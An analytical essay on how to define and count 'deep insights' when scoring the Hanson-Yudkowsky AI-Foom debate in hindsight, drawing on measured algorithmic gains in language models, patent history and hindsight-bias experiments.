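# What counts as a deep insight when scoring AI progress in retrospect

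## The claim that has to be scored

Artificial intelligence has improved greatly since the early 2010s, and people disagree about why. Some give most of the credit to a few deep insights, meaning pieces of knowledge that each make a whole range of problems easier to solve. Others credit many small ideas, more data and cheaper computing power. Much of the current argument goes back to a debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

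Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog in late 2008, in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and in further essays until 2013, when Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They were mainly concerned with "foom", a fast, local rise of one AI system to far beyond human ability through self-improvement. The number of insights entered the debate as a premise. Yudkowsky pictured a small team that finds a few new principles of intelligence, builds them into a program and sets off foom. Hanson thought it unlikely that enough principles that powerful remained to be found.

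### What the two debaters claimed

Yudkowsky wrote in a December 2008 list of his positions that "Intelligence is mostly about architecture" and "Architecture is mostly about deep insights". By architecture he meant the general design that lets a mind learn, not the facts it has stored. His model case was the Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, which a program can use to reason about causes.

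In the 2011 debate, he guessed that "about ten more insights" remained, definitely not one and probably not a hundred. He argued that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it repetitive, and that some thirty thousand genes build the entire body, so the brain's design has little room for a thousand separate mathematical principles. He then compared what cognitive science already explained with what it did not, using Judea Pearl's work on causality as his unit for one insight. He granted that this was one of his more intuitive arguments and harder to quantify.

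A smaller figure, "one or two", comes up a few pages later in Hanson and Yudkowsky, but it measures something different from the ten. Hanson had said that a program in a basement would need many powerful architectural discoveries to outgrow the rest of the world, and Yudkowsky answered that one or two would be enough. So "about ten" is the number of insights needed to get from the science of 2011 to an intelligence that people know how to build, while "one or two" is the lead that a single project needs to win. The history of AI since 2011 is much better evidence about the ten than about the one or two, because no project has yet won such a race.

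When Yudkowsky defined an insight in 2008, Hanson accepted the definition and added that insights vary enormously in scope and probably follow something like a power law, with many narrow ones and a few wide ones. The dispute depends on how steep that power law is, which Hanson never specified. Suppose that insights ten times as wide are ten times as rare. Then a thousand insights of at least width 1 include a hundred of at least width 10 and ten of at least width 100, and each tenfold band of width contributes about the same total. If the wide ones are a hundred times as rare, small insights account for nearly all of the total. If they are only three times as rare, a few of the widest insights account for most of it.

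Hanson based his case for small insights on the history of technology. Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team showed the first computer mouse in 1968, understood early what personal computing would look like, but his group did not pull ahead of others. Hanson concluded that most tools need, besides a few key insights, "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He applied this lesson to AI by analogy, with support from his own nine years as an AI researcher. He reported that older people in the field see most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. After the 2011 debate, he restated his position in a blog post, *Debating Yudkowsky*, writing that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously" and that new architecture deserves "only small credit" for recent ones. He gave most of the credit to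 hardware and to content, the accumulated knowledge that a system draws on. For today's language models, content is mainly the text they train on.

The two positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2011 that he too expected incremental gains to take over eventually, after very large insights at the start. Hanson said that if an improvement to a mind came as a million little pieces, he would call it content, even where Yudkowsky might call it architecture. Hanson has also named evidence that could change his view. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he would like to see examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance.

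In December 2008, Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights that each double a system's effectiveness multiply it by 2^20, or about a million. He thought this nowhere near enough for one machine to overtake the world, which he guessed would take a factor of 10^20. Yudkowsky objected that an AI past its critical point would need to improve by a factor of a hundred to a million to reach advanced nanotechnology, with further growth afterwards. Twenty insights must each bring a tenfold gain to reach 10^20, a twofold gain to reach a million, and only a 26 percent gain to reach a hundred. Twenty insights could therefore be far too few for Hanson's threshold and enough for Yudkowsky's, so counting insights without measuring their sizes cannot settle who was right.

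The answer matters because it changes how likely a sudden local jump is. If a few findable insights carry most of the gain, one team may hold a decisive insight that everyone else lacks. If progress consists of many small insights, they take longer to collect and they leak. In Hanson's example, a team may have thirty tricks its rivals lack, but the rivals have thirty others, so the net lead is small. Heavy dependence on compute also makes such a jump less likely, because it is harder for a program to improve quickly or unnoticed if it must first acquire a lot of hardware. But a member of the Jane Street audience pointed out that a single idea leaks more easily than a large, interlinked body of knowledge, and Yudkowsky had insisted in 2008 that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from how soon, and by how large a group, people will find them.

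### Training, loss and compute

Most of the evidence since the debate comes from neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

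Loss is the model's average prediction error, and lower is better. For each word, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that occurred. If a model gave the correct words in a three-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its errors in base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, and its loss is 2. A model that gave each of them 1/2 would have a loss of 1. Loss lets researchers compare two methods on one scale, although the same drop in loss does not always bring the same gain in useful ability.

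Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. It grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a model twice as large, trained on twice as much text, needs about four times the compute. Developers can increase it by buying more chips, buying faster ones, or running them for longer.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, data and model size grow. In a simple version, loss = floor + a × C^(−b), where C is compute, the floor is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. If b = 0.1, for example, ten times the compute shrinks the removable part of the loss by about 21 percent, and halving that part takes 1,024 (2^10) times the compute. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, so a developer who trusts the curve can estimate a much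 larger model's loss before paying to train it.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the leading network design for language modelling before 2017. It reads text one word at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory, so each step has to wait for the one before. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer's central operation, attention, looks at all the earlier words at once and weighs how much each matters for the next prediction. During training, a Transformer can process all the positions in a passage in parallel, which suits graphics processors (GPUs) because they perform many operations at once. OpenAI's GPT models are Transformers.

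### How a 2023 review scored the debate

In 2023 a reviewer scored the book's predictions by asking which debater's view made later events more surprising. Yudkowsky won clearly on Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts that Hanson had thought promising. Hanson won on whether AI developers would converge on common designs and share improvements. Overall the reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead, but said that weighting the topics differently could make the two even.

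The reviewer sided firmly with Hanson on compute. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind of roughly human ability could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. As counterevidence, the reviewer cited AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Its creators wrote it to run on GPUs, which let them train a far larger network than would otherwise have been practical. Training took about a week. From then until 2020, the compute used in machine-learning training runs doubled about every six months, and the reviewer judged that this increase was nearly always key to the better results. This is good evidence against the view that hardware would hardly matter, but weaker evidence about the number of insights needed, since a field can need both enormous compute and a few deep ideas.

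The reviewer put the "few insights" claim in a separate group of predictions that were hard to call, and reached opposite verdicts on two readings of it. If the claim is about the kind of work that produces progress, Hanson comes out ahead. The reviewer based this on a general impression of the field and on an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to a hundred small improvements. If the claim means that a simple architecture will perform well over many domains, Yudkowsky comes out ahead, because GPT-3 is mostly one very large Transformer and does a wide range of things. The reviewer doubted that the second reading was in the text at all. Needing few insights doesn't imply a simple architecture, just as a few principles can explain how to steer a rocket even though rockets are complicated machines.

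A reply in the comments disputed the evidence for the first reading. The commenter argued that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 primarily through much more compute and the engineering needed to use it, and that the first system to reach a new level of ability often contains many hacks that later versions drop. They offered a bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code, and that "0 to 2 concrete insights" would best describe its difference from GPT-3, just as, in their view, it already described the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. For the same family of models, the review's count is about a hundred improvements and the reply's is about one. Altman's remark is a developer's informal summary and the commenter's figure is an outsider's judgement, so neither is a measurement. Better data on GPT-4 would narrow the gap, but four obstacles would remain.

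The most obvious problem is the lack of a definition. Yudkowsky said that an insight makes a range of problems easier to solve, but neither he nor Hanson said how much easier, or how wide the range must be, for the insight to count as deep. Without a threshold, a scorer could count GPT-4's hundred changes as a hundred deep insights or as none.

Hindsight also distorts the tally. The commenter who defended the short count called the Transformer's key insight "super simple", a judgment that is easier to make after 2017 than before. Others in the thread wondered whether researchers can tell a deep insight from a clever hack while they are making it, and one thought they often cannot. Yudkowsky has since complained that once an advance has happened, people can always find a smooth trend that fits it, even if it surprised them at the time.

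Scorers may also disagree about whether scaling is an insight, and the range "0 to 2" allows either answer. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and nearly the same architecture. A scorer who regards this as spending will count no insight and credit compute, much as Hanson's remark about old methods would suggest. Another may count one insight, possibly the largest of the decade, because somebody had to discover that scaling would work.

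Finally, ideas and compute are complements, meaning that each raises the value of the other. Another commenter on the review imagined researchers in 2008 receiving either a shipment of modern GPUs or the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. The commenter expected the paper to take them further, since they could buy more of the hardware of their day once they knew what to run on it. The reviewer thought that algorithms without huge compute had achieved almost nothing. These views can both be true, because the value of an idea depends on the hardware available to run it. If an idea makes every operation count three times over, a laboratory with one unit of compute gains the equivalent of two extra units, and a laboratory with a hundred units gains the equivalent of two hundred extra. We can't tell from the record of events alone whether to credit those two hundred units to the idea or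 to the hardware.

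## Defining an insight and deciding what counts as one

A scorer should choose a definition before looking at the record, since anyone who waits until afterwards can pick one that suits a side. The natural starting point is the definition Yudkowsky proposed during the 2008 debate.

### Yudkowsky's definition

In his November 2008 blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky defined an insight as a chunk of knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems". His main example was Newton's calculus. Someone who knows calculus can apply the same rules to the orbit of a planet and the cooling of a cup of tea, without inventing a new method for each.

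Yudkowsky's second example was the ribosome, which assembles a cell's proteins from genetic instructions. When it evolved, it could already build a far wider range of proteins than its cell was making, so later adaptations that depended on new proteins became much easier for evolution to find. Yudkowsky thought this was only "something like insight", because a person who has an insight also understands what is good about the idea, apart from any one use of it. He also imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, with each ability useful but none making the next sum easier. Eventually these special cases cover almost everything the creatures meet, and general addition would bring them no advantage.

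Yudkowsky also separated insights from cascades, in which one development leads to another. In his account, farming led to writing because settled farmers traded repeatedly and had to record their debts, but knowing how to farm doesn't help anyone design an alphabet. An idea followed by many others therefore counts as an insight only if it made other problems easier to solve.

He conceded in the same post that discoveries are hard to measure. Economists can study production because it repeats, but each discovery is different, and it is hard "to come up with a common currency for them". So his definition lacks a unit as well as a threshold. Read literally, it counts both calculus and a trick that saves 1 percent on a handful of problems as insights.

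The Median Group, which built an interactive model of when advanced AI might arrive, used a narrower definition than Yudkowsky's. According to *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, the group treats insights as fundamental advances in understanding that allow "improvements in capacity without increase in resources expended". Yudkowsky's "cost" could mean money, time or arithmetic operations, so a way to run networks on cheaper chips would count as an insight under his definition. The Median Group was trying to separate ideas from computing power, so it would probably classify the same discovery as computing power.

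### Five criteria for depth

People who call an idea deep may mean that it brought a large gain, helped with a wide range of problems, was new, was simple, or led to further ideas. Ideas often have some of these properties without the others.

The size of the gain comes closest to the common unit that Yudkowsky lacked. A scorer picks an older method as the reference algorithm and works out how many times more compute the older method needs to match the new one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured parts of modern language models this way by changing one component at a time in a small Transformer. SwiGLU, a newer version of the nonlinear step inside each layer, gave a gain of 1.17x. Rotary encoding, a way of marking word order, gave 1.44x over the method in the original Transformer. A scorer who measures only compute will miss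 ideas that help in other ways. RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range, saves little compute but makes training more stable. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, makes it far more useful but does not improve pre-training efficiency.

Breadth is the other half of Yudkowsky's definition, and it excludes tricks that help with a single task. A scorer could count the fields in which people use an idea without much redesign, such as text, images and speech. But the count depends on how the fields are divided. Translation, summarising and question answering used to be separate fields, and one language model now does all three, so an idea that improves language models could count as helping with three problems or one. Older ideas have also had longer to spread. And wide adoption is weak evidence of a large effect, because developers will adopt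 small improvements that are easy to add. Gundlach and colleagues list SwiGLU, with a gain of 17 percent, among the standard choices in current Transformers.

In 1990 the economic historian Joel Mokyr divided inventions by novelty into macroinventions, each built on "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent", and microinventions, the small steps that improve and adapt existing techniques. Novelty is useful in the AI debate because it distinguishes new ideas from the case Hanson had in mind, where an old method succeeds once someone runs it on enough hardware. A scorer can check for novelty by searching earlier work for precedents and, preferably, reading what specialists wrote at the time.

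*Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2021) tests Mokyr's distinction on all 13,070 patents granted in England between 1700 and 1850, ranked by quality. The word "new" appears in the titles of about 27 percent of the top 1 percent of patents and about 10 percent of the others. This suggests that novelty and importance are loosely related, though inventors wrote the titles to promote their own work. The top group also includes John Barber's gas turbine and Robert Stirling's hot-air engine, which were radically new but had little economic effect in the period, partly because the technology of the time could not exploit them. A scorer who relied on novelty alone would rank them with James Watt's steam engine.

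Yudkowsky wrote that a powerful human insight often approaches a closed form, meaning that applying it to a problem gives the answer without further search. Simplicity matters to the foom argument because a small team can more easily find a compact idea and build it into a program. One way to measure simplicity is to ask how short a description would let a competent engineer rebuild the idea. But ideas that matter little can also have short descriptions. Switching between common learning-rate schedules, which control how step size changes during training, takes about a line of code, and Gundlach and colleagues found that it changed efficiency by less than 5 percent. The length also depends on the reader. The four words "replace recurrence with attention" are enough for someone who knows both terms, but explaining the idea to someone who doesn't would take several pages.

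The last criterion is whether an idea led to a series of others. Mokyr's macroinventions do this by definition, since later microinventions build on them. In *Innovation as economic history*, Nuvolari (2026) compares them to the start of a new "technological paradigm", a framework in which engineers agree on which problems to solve and how. English patent data support this view. Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero found that microinventions cluster in time after major breakthroughs, while the breakthroughs themselves do not cluster. For a forecaster, whether an idea makes others easier to develop may matter more than its direct gain.

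The danger is crediting the founder with the successors' work. Edmund Cartwright's power loom was a working prototype with serious defects, and it raised productivity only after Thomas Johnson and Richard Roberts had improved it. A scorer who credits Cartwright with the whole gain and then credits Johnson and Roberts with their parts counts some of it twice. Lines of work also take time to develop. Economic historians now generally see the rise in British productivity growth from the early 1820s as a delayed effect of macroinventions from the second half of the eighteenth century. A scorer cannot yet apply this test fairly to an AI idea that is two years old.

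### Six cases

The table grades six well-known advances on all five criteria. Backpropagation computes, in one backward pass through a network, how changing each parameter would change the error. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each word to a few of many sub-networks, so most of the model is idle at any moment. Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning has a model write out intermediate steps and rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer. Only the grades in the first column rest on measurement or arithmetic. The others are judgements, and novelty is judged as of when the field adopted each idea.

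| Case | Size of gain | Breadth | Novelty | Simplicity | Opened a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Over 300,000x for a million parameters, against a naive method | High: nearly all neural networks | Low: older than the 1986 paper that popularised it | High | Yes |
| Training on GPUs (AlexNet, 2012) | 1x in FLOPs; large in time and money | High: nearly all neural networks | Low: others had done it before 2012 | Medium: easy to state, hard to carry out then | Yes |
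| Residual connections | Part of a 44x gain in image recognition; own share unknown | High: images and text | Medium: close relatives in the same year | High: one addition per layer | Yes |
| Attention and the Transformer | 7.2x to 352x | High: text, images, speech | Medium: old parts, new assembly | Medium | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts | About 2x to 4x | Medium: mainly very large models | Low: dates from 1991 | Medium: simple idea, delicate routing | Partly |
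| Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning | About 10x, with higher running costs | Medium: strongest where answers can be checked | Medium: old method, new use | High | Yes |

The figure for backpropagation depends heavily on the reference algorithm. Without backpropagation, a researcher could nudge one parameter at a time and rerun the network to see the effect. A network with a million parameters would need about a million runs for each training step, whereas backpropagation takes about as much computation as three, a saving of over 300,000x. The saving grows with the size of the network, and it is this large only because the comparison is with a method hardly anyone would use to train a big network.

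The switch to GPUs, by contrast, started the deep learning boom but has a measured gain of 1x, because GPUs perform the same operations faster and more cheaply without changing the number of FLOPs.

The other figures also have weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding by Hernandez and Brown that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Residual connections are one of several ideas behind that fall, and their share of it can't be worked out from the total. Gundlach and colleagues also take the 10x for reasoning from other researchers, Ho and Berg, who estimated it by comparing the move to reasoning models with an increase in pre-training compute.

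Estimates for mixture-of-experts vary with model size. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) matched ordinary models with about a quarter of the compute when training compute was modest, but the advantage narrowed as compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed several such comparisons and put the gain at 2x or less. For the Transformer, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a median of 7.2x, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. Gundlach and colleagues get 352x when they extrapolate their small experiments to the compute of 2023.

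Suppose a scorer calls an idea deep if it passes one chosen criterion. With a size threshold of 10x, backpropagation and reinforcement learning on reasoning are deep, and so is the Transformer if the scorer accepts the extrapolated figure. Four of the six ideas are deep if the criterion is high breadth, three if it is high simplicity, and five if it is clearly opening a line of research. None are deep on a strict reading of Mokyr's novelty test, because each had a precedent when the field adopted it. The count therefore ranges from zero to five depending on the criterion, even if scorers agree on every fact.

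Combining the criteria still leaves a choice. Five of the six ideas count as deep if either a large gain or high breadth is enough, but only backpropagation and the Transformer do if both are required.

Measures of the importance of English patents show similar disagreement on a much larger sample. Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero scored each patent by its mentions in the early technical and legal literature, its mentions in modern reference books, and how often biographical dictionaries include its inventor. The early mentions had a correlation of only about 0.07 with either of the other scores, and the two modern scores had a correlation of 0.30 with each other. Jonathan Hulls's steam-propelled ship of 1736 drew nine early references and none in the modern books, while John Kay's flying shuttle, a weaving device of 1733, drew one early reference and appears in all ten modern books. The researchers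 combined the scores into an index, which ranked chlorine bleaching 102nd, although Mokyr treats it as a macroinvention. They used the index only to rank patents and urged caution about where to draw the line between macroinventions and the rest.

A scorer can reduce the trouble by using different criteria for different questions. Yudkowsky's definition includes only two of the five, the fall in cost and the range of problems, so a scorer should use those two to decide whether an idea is a deep insight. Novelty helps show whether progress needed new ideas or only more hardware for old ones, simplicity helps show whether a small team could have found the idea, and the later work that built on it helps show what to expect next. A scorer who combines all five into one impression of depth will usually count the famous ideas.

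### Where one idea ends and the next begins

Even with agreed criteria, the count depends on how the scorer divides the record into ideas. The Transformer is the hardest case. Its 2017 design contains attention, residual connections and normalization, which other researchers had published between 2014 and 2016. The new step was to drop the recurrent network and use attention in its place. So a scorer can count the Transformer as one idea or as four.

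The evidence doesn't settle this, because Gundlach and colleagues compare a whole Transformer with a whole LSTM and do not measure attention or residual connections separately. Separate measurements would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a network gains 6x from attention and residual connections together and nothing from either alone. Removing either one would destroy the whole gain, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time would credit each with 6x. Multiplying the two results would give 36x, six times the actual gain.

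Gundlach and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in real models. They built a "Retro" Transformer by undoing four changes that developers have made since 2017, to the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word order and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the gains from each change measured alone gives 3.55x, but the four changes together gave 1.33x. With the switch from the LSTM included, the expected gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. As a possible explanation, they compare the components to car parts. A Model T engine would run worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in a Model T, so a test that swaps only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved.

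Ideas can also produce a larger gain together than the sum of their separate gains. *Unifying Mixture of Experts and Multi-Head Latent Attention for Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports this for mixture-of-experts combined with a method that compresses the memory attention uses, though only in small models. Still, testing an idea alone can evidently overstate or understate its value in combination, so a scorer cannot assume that separately measured gains add up to the combined gain.

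Historians have struggled with the same boundary. Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero doubt that gas lighting had one founding invention, because it was a system of several components. Mokyr names Philippe Lebon's "thermolamp" as the macroinvention and treats the later apparatus of William Murdock and Samuel Clegg as microinventions. But he accepts that a macroinvention sometimes takes several steps, all of them necessary. On that view, the Transformer can be a single macroinvention even though most of its parts are older.

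### Three ways to count

The easiest rule is to count each influential paper as one insight, or to weight papers by citations. Anyone can repeat the exercise. Hanson has argued from this kind of evidence, telling AI Impacts that academic progress is not lumpy in any field when measured by how much each paper is cited. But papers don't match insights one to one. The paper that introduced the Transformer contained several ideas, while mixture-of-experts is one idea spread over decades of papers, and companies now keep much of what they learn unpublished. Raw patent counts have the same weakness, since they give a steam engine and a minor improvement to a furnace equal weight. Counting by paper will therefore tend to find many small contributions, regardless of how progress actually happened.

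A second rule is to count every component that someone can remove or replace separately. Its great advantage is that each entry comes with a measured gain. Gundlach and colleagues' results give eight entries: the Transformer, a better balance between data and model size (3.7x), mixture-of-experts (up to 2x), the placement of normalization (1.87x), AdamW in place of an older training method (1.67x), rotary encoding (1.44x), SwiGLU (1.17x), and the type of normalization (1.09x). One of the eight counts with a threshold of 10x, two with 3x, five with 1.5x, and seven with 1.1x.

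The list is partly arbitrary, though. It has two entries for normalization because the experimenters tested its placement and its type separately, but they might have tested them as one. A scorer who wants to defend "many small ideas" can always produce more entries by dividing the changes further. The gains also overlap, so adding them overstates the total. On a logarithmic scale, the separate gains from the four changes in the Retro Transformer add up to more than four times the gain from all four together.

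The third rule counts the smallest bundle of components that gives most of the gain. The scorer chooses a reference algorithm, a level of compute and the share of the gain the bundle must keep, say 80 percent on a logarithmic scale. The scorer then removes components and measures the remaining bundle as a whole after each removal, stopping when any further removal would push the result below 80 percent. The remaining bundle counts as one insight, and a removed component counts separately only if its own gain passes the threshold. Under this rule, attention and residual connections count as one insight if neither achieves much without the other, and an optional refinement doesn't inflate the count.

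The same idea works for a whole period. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved 3,360x over the LSTM by 2023, the product of 352x from the switch to the Transformer, 3.7x from a better balance of data and model size, and 2.6x from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, these are 72, 16 and 12 percent of the progress. One advance is enough to cover 70 percent, but it takes two to cover 80 percent and at least three to cover 90. These figures are extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and a 25 percent error in one fitted quantity could put the total anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. Throughout that range, the Transformer and the rebalancing together account for most of the gain.

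The third rule is the best because it is the only one that measures ideas in the combinations people use. But testing every combination of six components takes 64 training runs, and few laboratories would pay for that at full scale, so in practice scorers will have to work from small models or partial tests.

Results from small models can be misleading. When Gundlach and colleagues compare fitted curves, the four later changes account for 1.33x of the 7.9x gain over the LSTM, or about 14 percent on a logarithmic scale, and the 2017 design passes an 80 percent threshold. When they compare individual training runs, the same four changes account for 2.7x of a 5.9x gain, or 56 percent, and the 2017 design falls below the threshold.

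The rule also favours Yudkowsky, because merging components lowers the count. A scorer should therefore record the number of parts in each bundle, so that the Transformer appears as one insight with four parts. Which figure matters depends on the claim. Yudkowsky's estimate of about ten insights concerned what humanity still had to discover, so attention, residual connections and normalization should each count if they pass the threshold. The bundle is more relevant to whether one team could pull far ahead, and there the history supports Hanson, because the team that assembled the Transformer took most of the parts from work others had already published.

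## Judging ideas without the benefit of hindsight

Under any rule for counting insights, a scorer has to judge how novel an idea was and how easily a small team could have found it, while already knowing which ideas worked. Hindsight bias tends to lead people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. This favours Hanson in his dispute with Yudkowsky, because an idea that looks predictable also looks small. A measured gain in compute is fairly safe from the bias, unlike a judgement of novelty or simplicity, because the number of operations an old method needs doesn't depend on what the scorer knows.

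### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight in 1975, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints them. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence stating how the war had ended. Each group got a different ending, so three of the four were false.

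Students who read an account without an ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. A Gurka victory got 21.3 percent from the first group and 38.4 percent from students who read that the Gurkas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment on four events, which allowed 24 such comparisons. The probability of the reported outcome rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

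The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. In one version, the fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" was rated 5.78 by students who read of a British victory, 4.28 by those given no ending, and 4.11 by those who read of a Gurka victory. Knowing the outcome can also make a breakthrough look incremental. In 2016, attention was one line of research among many, but anyone who knows that the Transformer succeeded sees the earlier papers on attention as steps towards it. Fischhoff compared hindsight to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one could have got lost.

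It can be reasonable to change an estimate after learning the outcome. Fischhoff pointed out that someone who had seen the Gurkas win two of four nearly identical wars could properly raise their estimate of the Gurkas' chances after another Gurka victory. The mistake is to believe that one would have given the higher estimate before learning the outcome. In his second experiment, 80 students read an ending and were told to answer as if they did not know it, yet they rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who did not know it. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of students at other universities who had not been told the outcome. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who had not. A scorer who tries to see the field as researchers saw it in 2016 faces much the same task.

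FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work, of which one succeeded and two failed. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The other failed attempt, by Pinto in 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms. Its reported result is worded almost the same as Seda's, so the two may share data.

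Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 study that is closer to a scorer's task because it concerned the results of scientific experiments. They found an effect of 0.40 with 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. A scorer can be fairly confident about the direction of the bias but much less confident about its size.

### The patent-law comparison

Courts often have to decide years later whether an idea was obvious when somebody had it. To get a US patent, an inventor must show something both new and non-obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Karshtedt (2021), in *Nonobviousness*, stresses that judges must apply this test as of a particular date, which under current law is the date the inventor filed the application.

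The Supreme Court set out the method in *Graham v. John Deere* in 1966. A court first establishes what the earlier technology contained, how the invention differs from it and how skilled an ordinary worker in the field was. It then decides whether the difference would have been obvious to that worker. Mandel (2016) points out in *A Nonobvious Comparison* that neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious". Yudkowsky and Hanson likewise left "deep" undefined.

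Courts also accept outside evidence, which lawyers call secondary considerations. If an industry had wanted a solution for years, or if skilled people had tried to find one and failed, the solution was probably not obvious. Commercial success is weaker evidence, since price or advertising can also make a product sell well. Copying by competitors and widespread licensing can also count.

Gregory Mandel, a law professor at Temple University, tested how hindsight affects judgements of whether an invention was obvious. He gave mock jurors a simplified background to a real patent dispute: the field, the earlier technology and the problem the inventor faced. The control group then said whether a solution would have been obvious. The hindsight group answered the same question after reading one more sentence, which revealed the invention. For a baseball training product, 34 percent of the control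 group and 71 percent of the hindsight group said the solution would have been obvious. For a fishing lure, the figures were 23 and 54 percent, so in both cases only the hindsight group had a majority who found the solution obvious.

Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, reports that explicit warnings to the jury did not reduce hindsight bias and that evidence such as commercial success did not eliminate it. This suggests that trying to be careful may not be enough to protect a scorer from the bias.

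Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, argue that courts have become too afraid of hindsight. Between the 1940s and 1982, obviousness was the reason for about 65 percent of patent holders' losses in infringement suits. The figure averaged under 15 percent from 1984 to 2001 and fell below 5 percent in 2005, before a Supreme Court decision in 2007 helped bring it back to nearly 20. They attribute part of the decline to judges who rejected findings of obviousness as hindsight. They also note that courts forbid hindsight and then, sometimes in the next sentence, rely on commercial success, which can only come after the invention.

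Their objection also partly applies to Mandel's numbers. His participants were law students, and neither group had the knowledge of people who make fishing lures for a living. So 23 percent is a less biased answer than 54, but it may not be the right one. Wittlin makes the related point in *Hindsight Evidence* that outcomes can be legitimate evidence about the decisions that led to them. An idea's later success across many fields is good evidence that it was broad, though it does little to show that anyone should have predicted that success.

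### Why an idea can look small

Hindsight bias is only one reason why a famous idea may look small. The idea may have had real precursors, or several people may have found it at about the same time. It can also have brought only a small gain at the scale where researchers first tested it, which is a matter for measurement. These reasons affect a score differently.

If an idea looks small only because the scorer knows the outcome, its score should not change. A real precursor, however, should lower the idea's novelty score and move part of the gain to an earlier date. Suppose a new method needs a sixth of the compute of standard practice, but an older paper that nobody followed up described a method that needed a quarter. The new step contributed a gain of 1.5x and the older idea contributed 4x. The total is still 6x, and the older idea may well be a deep insight. A scorer counting the insights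 behind progress should include it, but may have to leave it out if counting only those from a single decade.

Hindsight also makes weak resemblances look like precursors. In patent law, according to Mandel, a court may combine several earlier documents to show that an invention was obvious only if there was a reason to combine them. A scorer can require something similar, such as a document from before the discovery that applies the older idea to the same problem or recommends trying it. The Transformer's parts already existed, but that alone does not show that assembling them without a recurrent network was a small step.

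Several people often make the same discovery independently. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that this is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases, most of them with two discoverers. He also suspected that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others too, if those scientists had not dropped their own work on seeing the result in print. In AI, David Parker, Yann LeCun and a group around David Rumelhart each arrived at backpropagation for neural networks in the mid-1980s, after Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying method in 1970.

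An idea should not score lower for depth because more than one person or team discovered it independently. Calculus, Yudkowsky's own example of an insight, is just as useful even though Leibniz developed it independently of Newton. Independent discovery does reduce the advantage one team can expect from the idea. If a rival would have found it within a year, the first team's lead is at most about a year, even when the idea is very powerful. Independent discoveries therefore support Hanson on foom, but they don't weaken Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence depends on deep insights.

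### Collecting evidence from the time

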